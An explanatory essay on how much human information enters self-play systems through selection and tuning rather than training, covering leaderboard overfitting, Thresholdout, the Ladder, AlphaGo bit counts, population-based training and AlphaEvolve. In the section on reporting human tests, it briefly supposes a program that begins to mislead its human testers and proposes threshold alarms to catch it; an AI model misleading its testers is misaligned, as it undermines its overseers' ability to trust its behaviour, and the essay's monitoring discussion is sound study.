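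Picking one of 27 versions gives at most 4.8 bits of information about what Arena voters like. Companies can also learn from the questions and votes that their models collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks.

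Kaggle's entrants overfitted little, but Arena scores can mislead because companies choose which of their scores to make public. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and let each company test only a few versions at once, for example three.

### What a chosen setting reveals about one person

Privacy researchers ask whether someone who sees the chosen settings, or hyperparameters, can tell if a particular person's record was in the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, call hyperparameters a narrow channel, but they constructed a case in which the chosen value leaks information about the data. They tuned one setting of a simple classifier on 40 data points, then added eight outliers and tuned it again. Raising the setting only reduced accuracy without the outliers,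 but the best value with them was about 8. Anyone who sees that 8 was chosen can therefore guess that the outliers were present.

Differential privacy limits what such guesses can achieve. In its simplest form, it requires that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. A low ε means the result reveals little about any one person.

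Training m times and keeping the best result can raise the privacy parameter from ε to mε. Suppose a run is e^ε times as likely to fail when a certain person's record is in the training data. The best of m runs is a failure only if all m fail, which is e^(mε) times as likely with the record as without it. For ε = 0.1 and 100 runs, the factor is about 22,000.

Papernot and Steinke avoid this by making the number of runs random. A failed final result then most likely means that there were few runs, so the factor has few runs over which to build up. They prove that the total is at most 2ε for one way of drawing the number, and an earlier result by Liu and Talwar gives 3ε for another. For ε = 0.1, these correspond to factors of about 1.2 and 1.35, whatever the average number of runs. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) still consider this increase substantial, and in *Practical Differentially Private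 Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* they reduce it by tuning on a random part of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the whole.

These figures are upper limits, and they apply only if every run is differentially private, which ordinary training isn't. An audit gives a lower limit on the real leak. The auditor tunes many times with and without a person's record and checks how often the chosen setting reveals whether the record was included.

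### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Differential privacy also protects test sets. If a test's answers hardly depend on any single example in it, nobody can use them to fit a model to those examples. Dwork and colleagues built this idea into Thresholdout, a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a question whose answer lies between 0 and 1, such as how accurate a certain classifier is.
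2. The program works out the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus random noise), it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

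Dwork and colleagues gave their simulated analyst the same coin-toss data but allowed access to the held-out set only through Thresholdout. The analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out set, and the reported accuracies were close to the true ones. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 numbers did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Another method, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of alarms. A thousand unrestricted yes/no answers can carry 1,000 bits of information. If at most five of them can be alarms, about 8 trillion sequences of answers are possible, which amounts to 43 bits.

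Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests. It works like this:

1. An entrant submits a model, and the program computes its error on the hidden labels.
2. If the error is lower than the entrant's best so far by more than a fixed step η, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
3. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

An error can fall by η only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so most submissions produce no new information. Blum and Hardt count at most (1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits for t submissions. The table applies this bound to 1,000 submissions and a test with 10,000 examples.

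| What the entrant sees | Most bits released |
|---|---|
| Every exact score | 13,300 |
| Every score, rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4,400 |
| Ladder with a step of 5 points | 360 |

Rounding alone leaves a test open to a simple attack. An entrant submits random guesses for a set of yes/no labels, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the vote should match about 61% of the labels, even though the guesses use no knowledge of the task. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the organisers round scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. The attacker only needs to know whether each submission scored above 50%, and a rounded score usually shows this. The Ladder withholds most of this information, because each success makes the next one harder.

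Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets it automatically from how much the two models' errors vary. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the ranking barely changed. The protection weakens if one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This is also a reason to worry about private variants.

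### Reporting human tests in a data-free project

Suppose a team trains a Go program by self-play and wants to publish how often it agrees with professionals and how much strong players like its style, without letting either result influence the program. The Ladder would be the wrong tool because it ensures that published improvements are real, and the team wants to avoid selecting even for real improvements in how much people like the program. Thresholdout has the same drawback. It also needs a second set of human judgments as its training set, and the designers could learn from those judgments directly.

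The safest arrangement is to delay the results:

1. Before training, the team writes down how it will choose the final network, using only wins and losses, and which human tests it will report.
2. Somebody outside the design team keeps the professional games and recruits the players.
3. The team freezes the code, the settings and the chosen checkpoint.
4. The outsider runs the human tests and publishes every result, including any for networks the team rejected.

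Information from these tests cannot then reach the program, but it can reach the next one, so a team that builds a successor should count it as influenced by the published results.

Sometimes a team needs test results during training, for example to learn whether the program has begun to mislead the people who test it. It could borrow from SparseValidate and have the outsider raise an alarm only when a result crosses a threshold fixed in advance. With 100 checks and at most three alarms, the answers carry at most 17.4 bits. That limit doesn't cover anything else the outsider tells the team, such as a casual remark that the latest network plays well.

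It is harder to say what the measurements in this section imply for data-free systems, because nearly all of them come from models trained on human labels. Those labels already contain far more information about people than a test score could. In a data-free system, the few bits that come through testing might be the only information about people the system gets.

Most of these studies also measure information about one particular test set, but human preferences are much broader. If a design gets better at predicting how people in general label photographs, it scores higher on both the old test and a new one, so the comparison shows no overfitting. Similarly, if 1,000 people rate ten networks, differential privacy can hide what each person said while still letting the team learn which network most of them prefer. Even Arora and Zhang's referee knows a great deal about people, because human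 tastes existed before the test set did. Telling him to favour networks that people find charming would take very few bits, yet it could put a lot of human judgment into a system.

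## How does selection compare with training on human data directly?

Training on human records can give a system far more information about people than choosing among finished systems can. The difference is easiest to estimate for Go, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games and AlphaGo Zero without them.

### The information in AlphaGo's human games

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo's first network to predict human moves. Its examples came from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on the KGS Go Server. The games contain 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the player chose. The researchers set aside a million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million.

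A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so identifying one of them takes at most about eight bits. This gives a crude ceiling on the information in the training set:

28.4 million × log₂ 250 ≈ 226 million bits

Training also used rotated and reflected copies of every position and went over them repeatedly, for about 5.4 billion examples in all. The copies add nothing to the total because they contain no further information about the players.

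This ceiling is much too high. The network that played in AlphaGo's matches had about 3.9 million weights, going by its published layer sizes. At 32 bits each, they could store no more than about 124 million bits. Human moves are also fairly easy to guess. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) notes that the five moves the network ranked highest included the human's choice almost 90% of the time. Someone who has the network therefore needs about 3.4 bits on average to identify the human's move, first by learning whether it is one of the five and then which move it is.

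A self-play network can predict many human moves without human data, because they are good moves and it can find those on its own. A better estimate therefore counts only the information that human moves add to the network's predictions. If the network gave the human's move a probability of p, learning the move adds log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%.

The average for the KGS games is probably between two and five bits per move:

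- AlphaGo Zero's favourite move matched the professional's about half the time. It takes one bit to say whether the two match and, when they don't, about eight more to pick out the right move from the rest. That averages about five bits, assuming that strong amateurs are as predictable as professionals.
- A network trained on human games should predict people at least as well as a self-play network does. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested such a network, which KataGo's developers had released, on amateur games from a different server. It gave the moves of 6-dan players a typical probability of 0.214 and those of 9-dan players 0.247 (these are geometric means). They correspond to 2.2 and 2.0 bits per move.

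The table assumes three bits for the self-play network, which is a guess within this range, and 2.1 bits for the human-trained one.

| What someone has before seeing the human's move | Bits the move adds | Total for 28.4 million positions |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of Go | 8 | 226 million |
| A self-play network's favourite move | About 5 | About 140 million |
| A self-play network's probabilities for every move | 3 (assumed) | 85 million |
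| The probabilities of a network trained on human games | About 2.1 | 60 million |

The last 60 million bits come from individual choices that even the human-trained network can't predict. A network could memorise them, but they wouldn't help it predict new games. The difference between the last two rows, about 25 million bits, comes from habits players share that good play doesn't explain. If the self-play network's figure were 2.5 bits instead of 3, the difference would be about 11 million bits, and at 4 bits it would be about 54 million.

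Even this probably overstates how much information the games contain about human habits, because one habit can make millions of moves easier to predict. For example, Hsueh and Ikeda found that a human-trained network underestimated people's tendency, strongest in weak players, to play close to their opponent's last move. They multiplied each move's probability by a weight that falls with distance, and tried six values for how steeply it falls. For players ranked 16 kyu, who are far below dan level, this raised the share of moves that the network predicted correctly from 40.0% to 46.8%. It also reduced the information needed to record each move by about 0.4 bits. Over a million such moves, the reduction would total some 400,000 bits, yet choosing among six values takes only 2.6 bits and the formula fits on a few lines.

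The 25 million bits are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the shared habits a network could learn from these games. The example also shows that someone who already knows about a habit can sometimes write it into the design without using the records. A few hundred bits may then have the same effect as a large collection of games.

Counting positions is even more misleading when the network has to predict who wins. The 160,000 KGS games provide at most 160,000 bits of information about who won, however many positions they contain. When Silver and colleagues trained a network to predict the winner from these positions, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. To fix this, they generated 30 million self-play games and trained on a single position from each. The two errors were then almost equal (0.226 and 0.234).

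### What one training signal carries

| Signal | Most bits it can carry | How often it arrives | Whose judgment it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human Go move | 8, or about 3 beyond a self-play network | Every position | The player's |
| A preference between two outputs | 1 | Every pair that someone compares | The rater's |
| A win or a loss | 1 | Every game | Nobody's, since the rules decide |
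| A choice among 32 combinations of hyperparameters | 5 | Once per finished design | Depends on the test |

An average KGS game has 184 positions. At 0.9 bits per position, one game contains about 165 bits of shared habits. A team would therefore need at least 165 preference comparisons to convey as much, and more if the answers were predictable.

A hyperparameter choice conveys more bits than a preference, but a team makes few such choices. Conveying 165 bits would take 33 choices among 32 combinations, at 5 bits each. The inner loop can process a thousand games in the time people need to think about one of these choices.

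*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes similar calculations for language models. It compares supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given text, with reinforcement learning. Supervised learning provides information with every token (a word or part of a word), while reinforcement learning typically provides one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million attempts. By the same count, it received at most about 5.3 million bits, which is less than the estimate for shared habits in the KGS games.

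These limits led the company to predict that reinforcement learning would need to change very little in a model. To test this, it froze a model's eight billion weights and trained a small add-on with three million adjustable values. The model did as well on mathematics as when all its weights were trained. This fits the prediction, but a small add-on could also be enough because the useful change happens to be simple. The result therefore doesn't measure how many bits the rewards carried.

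One bit per answer is usually an overestimate, and *bits per sample* points out that a reward carries far less information for most of training. If a model solves 1% of its problems, a pass/fail reward carries 0.08 bits on average, because almost every attempt fails. Self-play avoids this problem, since a program that plays an equally strong copy of itself wins about half its games.

The count for supervised learning is less reliable. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's weights can store about three bits per token of training text, though they may hold less. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that two tokens can push a model's weights in nearly the same direction, so counting tokens can greatly overstate how much a model learns. In distillation, a second model grades every token the first one writes.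 *SRPO* (2026) reports that this needs 10 to 100 times fewer training steps than a single reward at the end. Answers often run to thousands of tokens, so the gain is much smaller than the token count suggests, and many of the grades are probably redundant.

Still, the main comparison seems right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses the resulting puzzle of why reinforcement learning works so well while supplying so little information. AlphaGo is an early example. Silver and colleagues trained the first network on human moves for three weeks, then refined a copy for one day with 1.28 million games of self-play. The results of those games supplied at most 1.28 million bits, yet the refined network won more than 80% of its games against the original.

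AlphaGo's search nevertheless worked better when it used the original, human-trained network to suggest moves, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves while the refined network concentrated on one. Training on wins and losses had partly removed something the network had learned from human games. Someone selecting networks by raw playing strength would have kept the refined one, even though it was less useful inside AlphaGo.

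### Why resemblance to people is poor evidence of a leak

AlphaGo Zero's moves look somewhat human, as one might expect if human judgment entered through the outer loop. Its networks predicted 49.0% of professional moves after three days of training and 51.3% after 40 days, not far below the 54.3% predicted by the network trained on human games.

The comparison isn't quite even. The 40-day network was about twice as deep as the other two, which may explain some of its improvement. The human-trained network had also learned from amateur games. It predicted 60.4% of moves in new KGS games but only 54.3% in professional games.

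Even so, the human-trained network was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues are inconsistent about which network better predicted who won the professional games. They favour the human-trained network in their main text, but in their table it has a larger error than the self-play networks (0.207, against 0.177 and 0.180). If the table is right, the self-play networks were also better at predicting the winners of human games.

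Most of the similarity probably comes from Go itself, where the same moves are strong for people and programs. During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered five joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals commonly use. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common in professional games, but it later preferred a variation that professionals hadn't known. A preference for whatever wins would explain both steps, while a preference for human openings would not explain why it abandoned one.

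Shogi provides similar evidence. In *Improving the Human-Likeness of Game AI's Moves by Combining Multiple Prediction Models*, Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda sorted online players into six groups by rating and trained a network on each group's games. They compared how well these networks and DLshogi, a champion program based on AlphaZero, predicted human moves. DLshogi predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', and for the top group it predicted better than all the networks trained on human games. We would expect this if DLshogi's moves resemble human moves because both are good. However, the human-trained networks had only about 127,000 games each, which makes them easier to beat, and the argument holds only if DLshogi learned little from human games.

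Programs can also influence how people play. Professionals now study with Go programs, and KataGo's human-trained network has separate settings for play before and after AlphaZero-style openings became popular. Hsueh and Ikeda found that mixing in a self-play network's predictions improved the human-trained network's accuracy on professional games by 1.3 points for 2012 and 2.0 points for 2022. The larger gain for 2022 could be due to professionals copying programs, although two samples of 1,000 games aren't enough to establish that. Anyone who looks for a leak by comparing a new program with recent human games may be partly comparing it with older programs.

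A lack of resemblance to human play doesn't show that human information is absent either. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested two reinforcement-learning agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. One agent learned from scratch and predicted 29.1% of the orders people gave. The other started from a network trained on human games but predicted only 37.8%. By this measure, self-play had apparently erased much of what the second agent's initial network had learned from human games.

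### When the rules allow many good ways to play

A strong move in Go is strong whoever the opponent is, but a good move in a cooperative game often depends on what your partner expects. For example, two people walking towards each other can avoid colliding by both stepping left or both stepping right. Self-play will settle on one of these conventions, but it can't show which one people use.

Selection can help only a little in matching human conventions. Suppose a task has 20 independent conventions, each with two equally good versions, and every training run settles on a random version of each. A typical agent will share 10 conventions with people, the best of 16 agents about 14, and the best of 1,024 about 17. Finding an agent that shares all 20 would take about a million agents, whereas recordings of people could reveal all 20 within a few games, if every convention comes up.

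Diplomacy has features of both kinds of game, because players compete but need allies. Jacob and colleagues combined search with human data by giving their program this goal:

U = u − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here u is the expected score, π is the program's strategy, τ is the strategy of a network trained to imitate people, and D is the KL divergence between the two strategies. The constant λ determines how heavily the objective penalizes departures from human play. At λ = 0 the program maximizes only its expected score, and a very large λ makes it copy the human-trained network.

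At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the human-trained network did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and predicted people about 6% better. Picking λ from a short list takes only a few bits of information, and it determines how much the human games matter. But the choice would be useless without τ, because λ contains no information about what people do.

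Jacob and colleagues tested a search setting in Go that controls how far the program can depart from a network trained on human games. Without search, the network predicted 57.8% of professional moves. With search, five settings gave between 57.1% and 58.5%. Choosing the setting that best matched human play therefore gained 0.7 points over the network alone, and most of that gain must have come from the search itself. Nearly all of the accuracy came from training on human games.

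Much of the research on cooperating with people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup in a small kitchen. They earn points together, so they have to divide up the work and avoid blocking each other. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and trained two imitators on separate parts of the recordings. They used one as a practice partner for a new agent and the other as a stand-in for people in tests.

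Agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in and with real people. The agent that had practised with an imitator of human play generally did better with people. This is direct training on human data, although the agent learned to respond to human-like play and never copied human moves itself.

The stand-in gives human data a second way to influence the final agent. Suppose a team trains ten agents by self-play and keeps the one that works best with the stand-in. None of the agents has trained on human data, but the choice can carry up to 3.3 bits of information from the recordings. Keeping the practice partner and the stand-in separate makes the test fairer, but the choice can still carry that information.

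Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found a way to do without human partners in training, which they describe in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each one at the start, partway through and at the end of its training. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
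2. Train a new agent to work with all of them.

The new agent can't rely on any one convention, so it has to adapt to its partner. In a study with 114 people, it scored higher than both a self-play agent and an agent that had practised with models that imitate humans. Participants also preferred it as a partner.

This agent trained without human data, but the researchers also tested variants of the method with a stand-in for a human partner, which was trained on the recordings from Carroll and colleagues. If those scores helped them decide which variant to develop, some human information came in through selection. A choice among four variants carries at most two bits of information, and the agent couldn't have learned how people move around a kitchen from so little. The variety of partners is a much better explanation of its success.

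Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) vary the kitchen instead of the partner in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent trains with a single partner across a huge number of computer-generated layouts, and they report that it worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. In both projects, people contributed a general idea about what makes a good partner, and a program turned it into millions of training games. Like the rule about distance in Go, this idea is short enough to write down but affects every game the agent plays.

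Selection can replace human data when training produces some candidates with the desired behaviour and a test can identify them. If no candidate behaves that way, people must change the training or add data. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, changed the training so that the agent no longer needed prior information about people's conventions.

### Generated tables and real ones

TabPFN is an example outside games in which developers used real data first for selection and later for training. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced this network in *TabPFN* (2022). It fills in missing labels in tables, such as whether each patient in a list has a disease. A program generates artificial training tables by creating random chains of cause and effect and drawing numbers from them. The network receives some rows with labels and learns to predict the labels of the other rows. It then predicts missing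 labels in real tables the same way, without changing its weights.

The original network trained only on artificial tables, but its developers used a collection of real tables to guide their work on the generator and the settings, much as Kataoka and colleagues chose their fractals by accuracy on photographs. The real tables helped determine what kind of artificial tables the network learned from, and these choices were enough to make it competitive with established methods on small tables.

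In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) then tested what direct training could add by continuing to train a later version of the network on a small collection of large real tables. Its predictions improved substantially on 29 tables from a standard benchmark. Choosing the generator by its results had therefore not captured all the useful information in real tables. Data quality also mattered, since the small, carefully chosen collection helped more than much larger, messier collections of tables from the web.

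This comparison probably makes selection look weaker than it is, because the network also received more training, and a better generator might have produced some of the same improvement. The comparison also tests the value of real data in general, not of human preferences. People decided which tables to collect, what to measure and which column to predict, but a table of blood tests mostly records facts about blood, whereas a table of film ratings would record what people like. The improvement shows that realistic tables are useful for training, but it doesn't measure how much a system gains from learning what people approve of.

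## What changes when the tuning itself is automated?

Automating the outer loop removes some human judgment, because a program selects networks by their scores, without anyone's opinion of how they play. But the program can run many more trials and adjust many more settings than people could, which can bring much more information about whatever the score measures into the finished system.

Whether automated tuning mostly reduces or increases human influence depends on the score it optimises. DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation to tune AlphaGo for win rate, which mostly reduced the influence of the engineers' opinions. If a panel had rated how natural the moves looked, and DeepMind had used those ratings as the score, the same tuning program could have put more of the panel's taste into AlphaGo than engineers could have by hand.

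### Selecting networks while they train

Developers usually finish training a network before they compare it with others. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, instead compared networks during training and copied the better ones. One version of their method works like this:

1. Start a population of networks, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters. The game experiments used between 10 and 80.
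2. Train each network for a while by ordinary gradient descent.
3. Score every network on the measure that the developers really care about.
4. Replace each network in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, including its weights and its settings.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and go back to step 2.
6. At the end, keep the network with the highest score.

Gradient descent can optimize a measure only if a program can calculate how a small change in each weight affects that measure. The score in step 3 doesn't have to meet this condition, so it could even be a person's rating. As scores, Jaderberg and colleagues used game points, the BLEU score (which measures how closely a translation matches a human translator's) and the Inception score (which uses an image classifier to grade generated pictures).

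On a set of 3D tasks, population-based training reached an average human-normalised score of 106%, compared with 93% for the same number of networks trained separately with random settings. It worked less well when the researchers copied only the weights or only the settings instead of both.

The translation experiment trained 32 networks for 400,000 steps and compared them every 2,000 steps, for a total of 200 rounds. Training the networks separately and keeping the best would carry at most five bits. In population-based training, the final network has one ancestor in each round, and identifying it among the 32 takes up to five bits, so the whole line of ancestors can carry up to 1,000 bits. After just four rounds, selection can raise the odds of a rare property by at most a factor of about a million.

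The amount of information is probably much smaller, because many comparisons change nothing and some reward luck. Jaderberg and colleagues note that agents that happen to explore well spread quickly through the population. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that the method is also greedy, since it favours whatever raises the score soon. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the training, and networks trained greedily can end up worse.

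This is still selection, because no gradient comes from the score. But the score decides which weights each later step starts from, so by the end it has influenced the weights much more than a single choice among finished networks could. A score in game points adds no information about people, while much of what BLEU adds is about how translators write (although the network scored with BLEU also trained directly on human translations).

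To avoid fitting the score too closely, Jaderberg and colleagues selected picture generators with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, then reported the results from a different classifier trained on ImageNet. The reported score still rose, from 6.45 to 6.89. A second classifier guards against fitting the quirks of the first, but not against absorbing how people label photographs in general.

### Tuning millions of settings by gradient

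Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, went further and used gradients to tune the hyperparameters too. Call the weights w, the hyperparameters λ, the training error L_T and the error on held-out validation data L_V. Training finds w\*(λ), the weights with the lowest training error for a given λ. Tuning then looks for the λ that gives the lowest validation error. When λ affects the validation error only through the weights, the slope to follow is

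dL_V/dλ = (∂L_V/∂w) · (∂w\*/∂λ)

The first factor tells us how the validation error changes when the weights move. The second tells us how the trained weights would move if we changed a hyperparameter slightly and finished training again. We can calculate this without retraining, because the slope of the training error is zero at the end of training and has to be zero again after the change:

∂w\*/∂λ = −(∂²L_T/∂w²)⁻¹ · (∂²L_T/∂w∂λ)

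The matrix in the first bracket has a row and a column for every weight, so inverting it exactly is impractical for a large network. Lorraine and colleagues approximate the inverse with the first few terms of a series. Their program alternates between several steps that adjust the weights and one step that adjusts the hyperparameters.

Lorraine and colleagues tested how much information hyperparameters could take in from validation data, using only 50 training and 50 validation photographs from CIFAR-10. AlphaGo Zero has a single penalty setting for all its weights, but they gave every weight in AlexNet its own, which made more than 50 million hyperparameters. The tuned network classified all 50 validation photographs correctly but did much worse on new ones. Its weights had never trained on the validation photographs, so information about them had reached the network through the penalties.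 The 50 validation labels, each with ten possible values, contain at most 166 bits of information.

In another experiment, the training images were the hyperparameters. A simple classifier trained on ten artificial images, one for each digit, and the program tuned all 7,840 of their pixels. All the real handwritten digits were in the validation set. Tuning turned the artificial images into recognisable digits, so the classifier in effect learned from people's handwriting, although its training set contained none. Ten such images can hold about 63,000 bits at 8 bits per pixel.

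Describing hyperparameters can therefore take many bits. The earlier counts were small because they covered only a few settings, each with a few possible values. Arora and Zhang could describe an image network in a few hundred bits, but describing the tuned AlexNet might require listing 50 million penalties, which would take 1.6 billion bits at 32 bits each.

The number of settings can also greatly overstate how much information they absorb. Lorraine and colleagues measured a language model's perplexity on test data, which is how badly it predicts the next word. Without tuning, it was 71.91. Tuning 7 hyperparameters lowered it to 66.40, and tuning about 1.7 million lowered it only slightly more, to 66.14.

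With this many settings, the validation data gives a better limit on how much information tuning can add. Ten thousand yes/no ratings contain at most 10,000 bits, however many settings a program fits to them. If a team tuned millions of settings in a self-play program to match such ratings, it could truthfully say that the training examples included no human data, but counting this as training on human data would make more sense. The method needs settings that can vary continuously, and it doesn't easily apply to settings of the training algorithm itself, such as the learning rate.

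### A learned learning rule

Researchers can also automate the choice of the formula that the inner loop minimises. People wrote AlphaGo Zero's formula, including what the network should predict and how to measure its errors. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced a way for a program to discover both. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a DeepMind team that includes David Silver, did this on a much larger scale:

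1. A neural network called the meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule.
2. A large population of agents play, each in its own environment. Besides choosing actions, each agent makes extra predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance.
3. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent's weights should change.
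4. The program measures how well the agents perform, calculates how the meta-network's weights affected this, and adjusts those weights.
5. After many repetitions, researchers can use the finished rule to train new agents.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it without changes on ProcGen (computer-generated games) and DMLab-30 (3D tasks). They then added both to the training environments to make Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had used. The rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including environments with very different screens and controls. They also improved as the researchers added more environments. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how undecided the agent would soon be between actions.

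People still chose the environments, the performance measure and the structure of the meta-network. They also designed many of the games, usually for other people to enjoy. The rule may therefore reflect features of games that people like, such as how often they give rewards. This influence is probably small, since the rule also works in quite different environments and its training included no records of people playing.

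Oh and colleagues have published the weights of Disco103, so other teams can train agents with it. Writing "use Disco103" in a design takes very few bits but brings in everything the meta-network learned. The description is short only if we assume the reader already has what it refers to. That assumption matters even more when the designer is a language model.

### Language models that write the code

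Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a DeepMind system that improves programs by having language models rewrite them. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an earlier program from a database, along with others that may serve as inspiration.
2. Put them in a prompt with their scores, and ask a language model for changes.
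3. Run the changed program and score it.
4. Save the program and its score in the database.

Population-based training changes settings at random, but AlphaEvolve's changes come from models trained on a great deal of human writing. One example prompt contains a request for an idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning". The model's response adds layers to an image network and replaces one standard training algorithm with another on the grounds that the second is generally better, which is common advice among engineers. Users can also include research papers in the prompt.

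AlphaEvolve did worse at finding fast ways to multiply matrices when the researchers removed the background information from its prompts or used only a small language model. This suggests that knowledge in the prompts and models helps, although a larger model may also reason better.

Google has already used AlphaEvolve in training its own Gemini, where it sped up one important calculation by 23% on average and cut training time by 1%. The score measured running time, so it didn't include anyone's opinion of Gemini's answers.

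People still have to decide what to score when the search is automated. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They watched results and edited the score, much like the participants who revised reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent.

### Human ideas in a program that learns without human games

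In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve on programs that learn games such as poker without human data. One method these programs use is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself repeatedly. For each decision, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done, and it chooses alternatives with high regret more often. Its final strategy is the average of its strategies over all the rounds.

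Gemini rewrote how the program adds up regrets, how it turns them into moves and how it takes the average. The score was exploitability, or how much players could gain on average by switching to the best reply. Li and colleagues calculated this exactly after 1,000 rounds on four small games they had picked. On the full set of 18 games, the best program AlphaEvolve found had the lowest exploitability in 15 and was among the top three in all 18.

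Three changes accounted for most of the program's success on new games. It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, discounts negative regrets much faster than positive ones, and predicts the next regret. Researchers had already published methods for predicting the next regret and for treating positive and negative regrets separately, though Gemini's version of the separate treatment is more extreme. So part of the program's design came from human ideas, even though it learned from no human games.

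The search also fitted the code to the four games it used. One added feature adjusts the program to how volatile the regrets are. Removing it typically made exploitability about seven times as high on those four games, but only about 7% higher on the others. Li and colleagues then cut the program down to its three main ideas, which made it about six times as exploitable on the original four games but reduced exploitability by about a quarter on the rest. The figure of 500 rounds may also result from the scoring, since it is exactly half of 1,000. All this comes from a single run of AlphaEvolve, so another run might have found different features.

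Human ideas about how to learn differ from information about people. We can tell them apart by asking whether a proposal would still be useful if people had different habits and tastes. Forgetting negative regrets faster would help a program find a strong poker strategy whatever people were like. The usefulness of a penalty for jerky walking, or of a list of popular chess openings to practise, would depend on what people like or do.

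A language model can suggest either kind, and it may suggest the second without being asked. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code. At up to 394 bits per 60-character line, as counted earlier, 300 lines could hold nearly 120,000 bits, enough for a table of human openings or a rough formula for what people find attractive. A human engineer could add the same things, so replacing the engineer with a language model mainly increases the number of proposals and the range of human knowledge behind them.

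The score can also come to depend more on human judgment. Novikov and colleagues allow a separate language model to grade qualities that are hard to calculate, such as how simple a program is, and allow those grades to influence selection. The model learned from human text what people call simple, so its grades partly depend on human opinion even though no person gives them. It can grade thousands of candidates, far more than a panel of people could review.

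One advantage of code over weights is that people can read it. Li and colleagues removed parts of their program to see which mattered, and a team could similarly search proposed code for references to human habits. It is much harder to find information that population-based training has selected into a network's weights.

### How much research AI does now

The AI company Anthropic says its engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company's model Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into its products and systems. Research has sped up much less. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but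 it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

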